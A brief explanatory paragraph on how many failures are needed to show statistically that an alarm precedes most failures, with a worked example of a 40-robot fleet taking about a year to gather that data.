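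Evaluating an alarm requires data from many failures. Showing with 95% confidence that an alarm precedes at least 90% of failures requires 29 failures, all preceded by an alarm. At one failure per 10,000 trips, a fleet of 40 robots each making 20 trips a day would take about a year to record that many.
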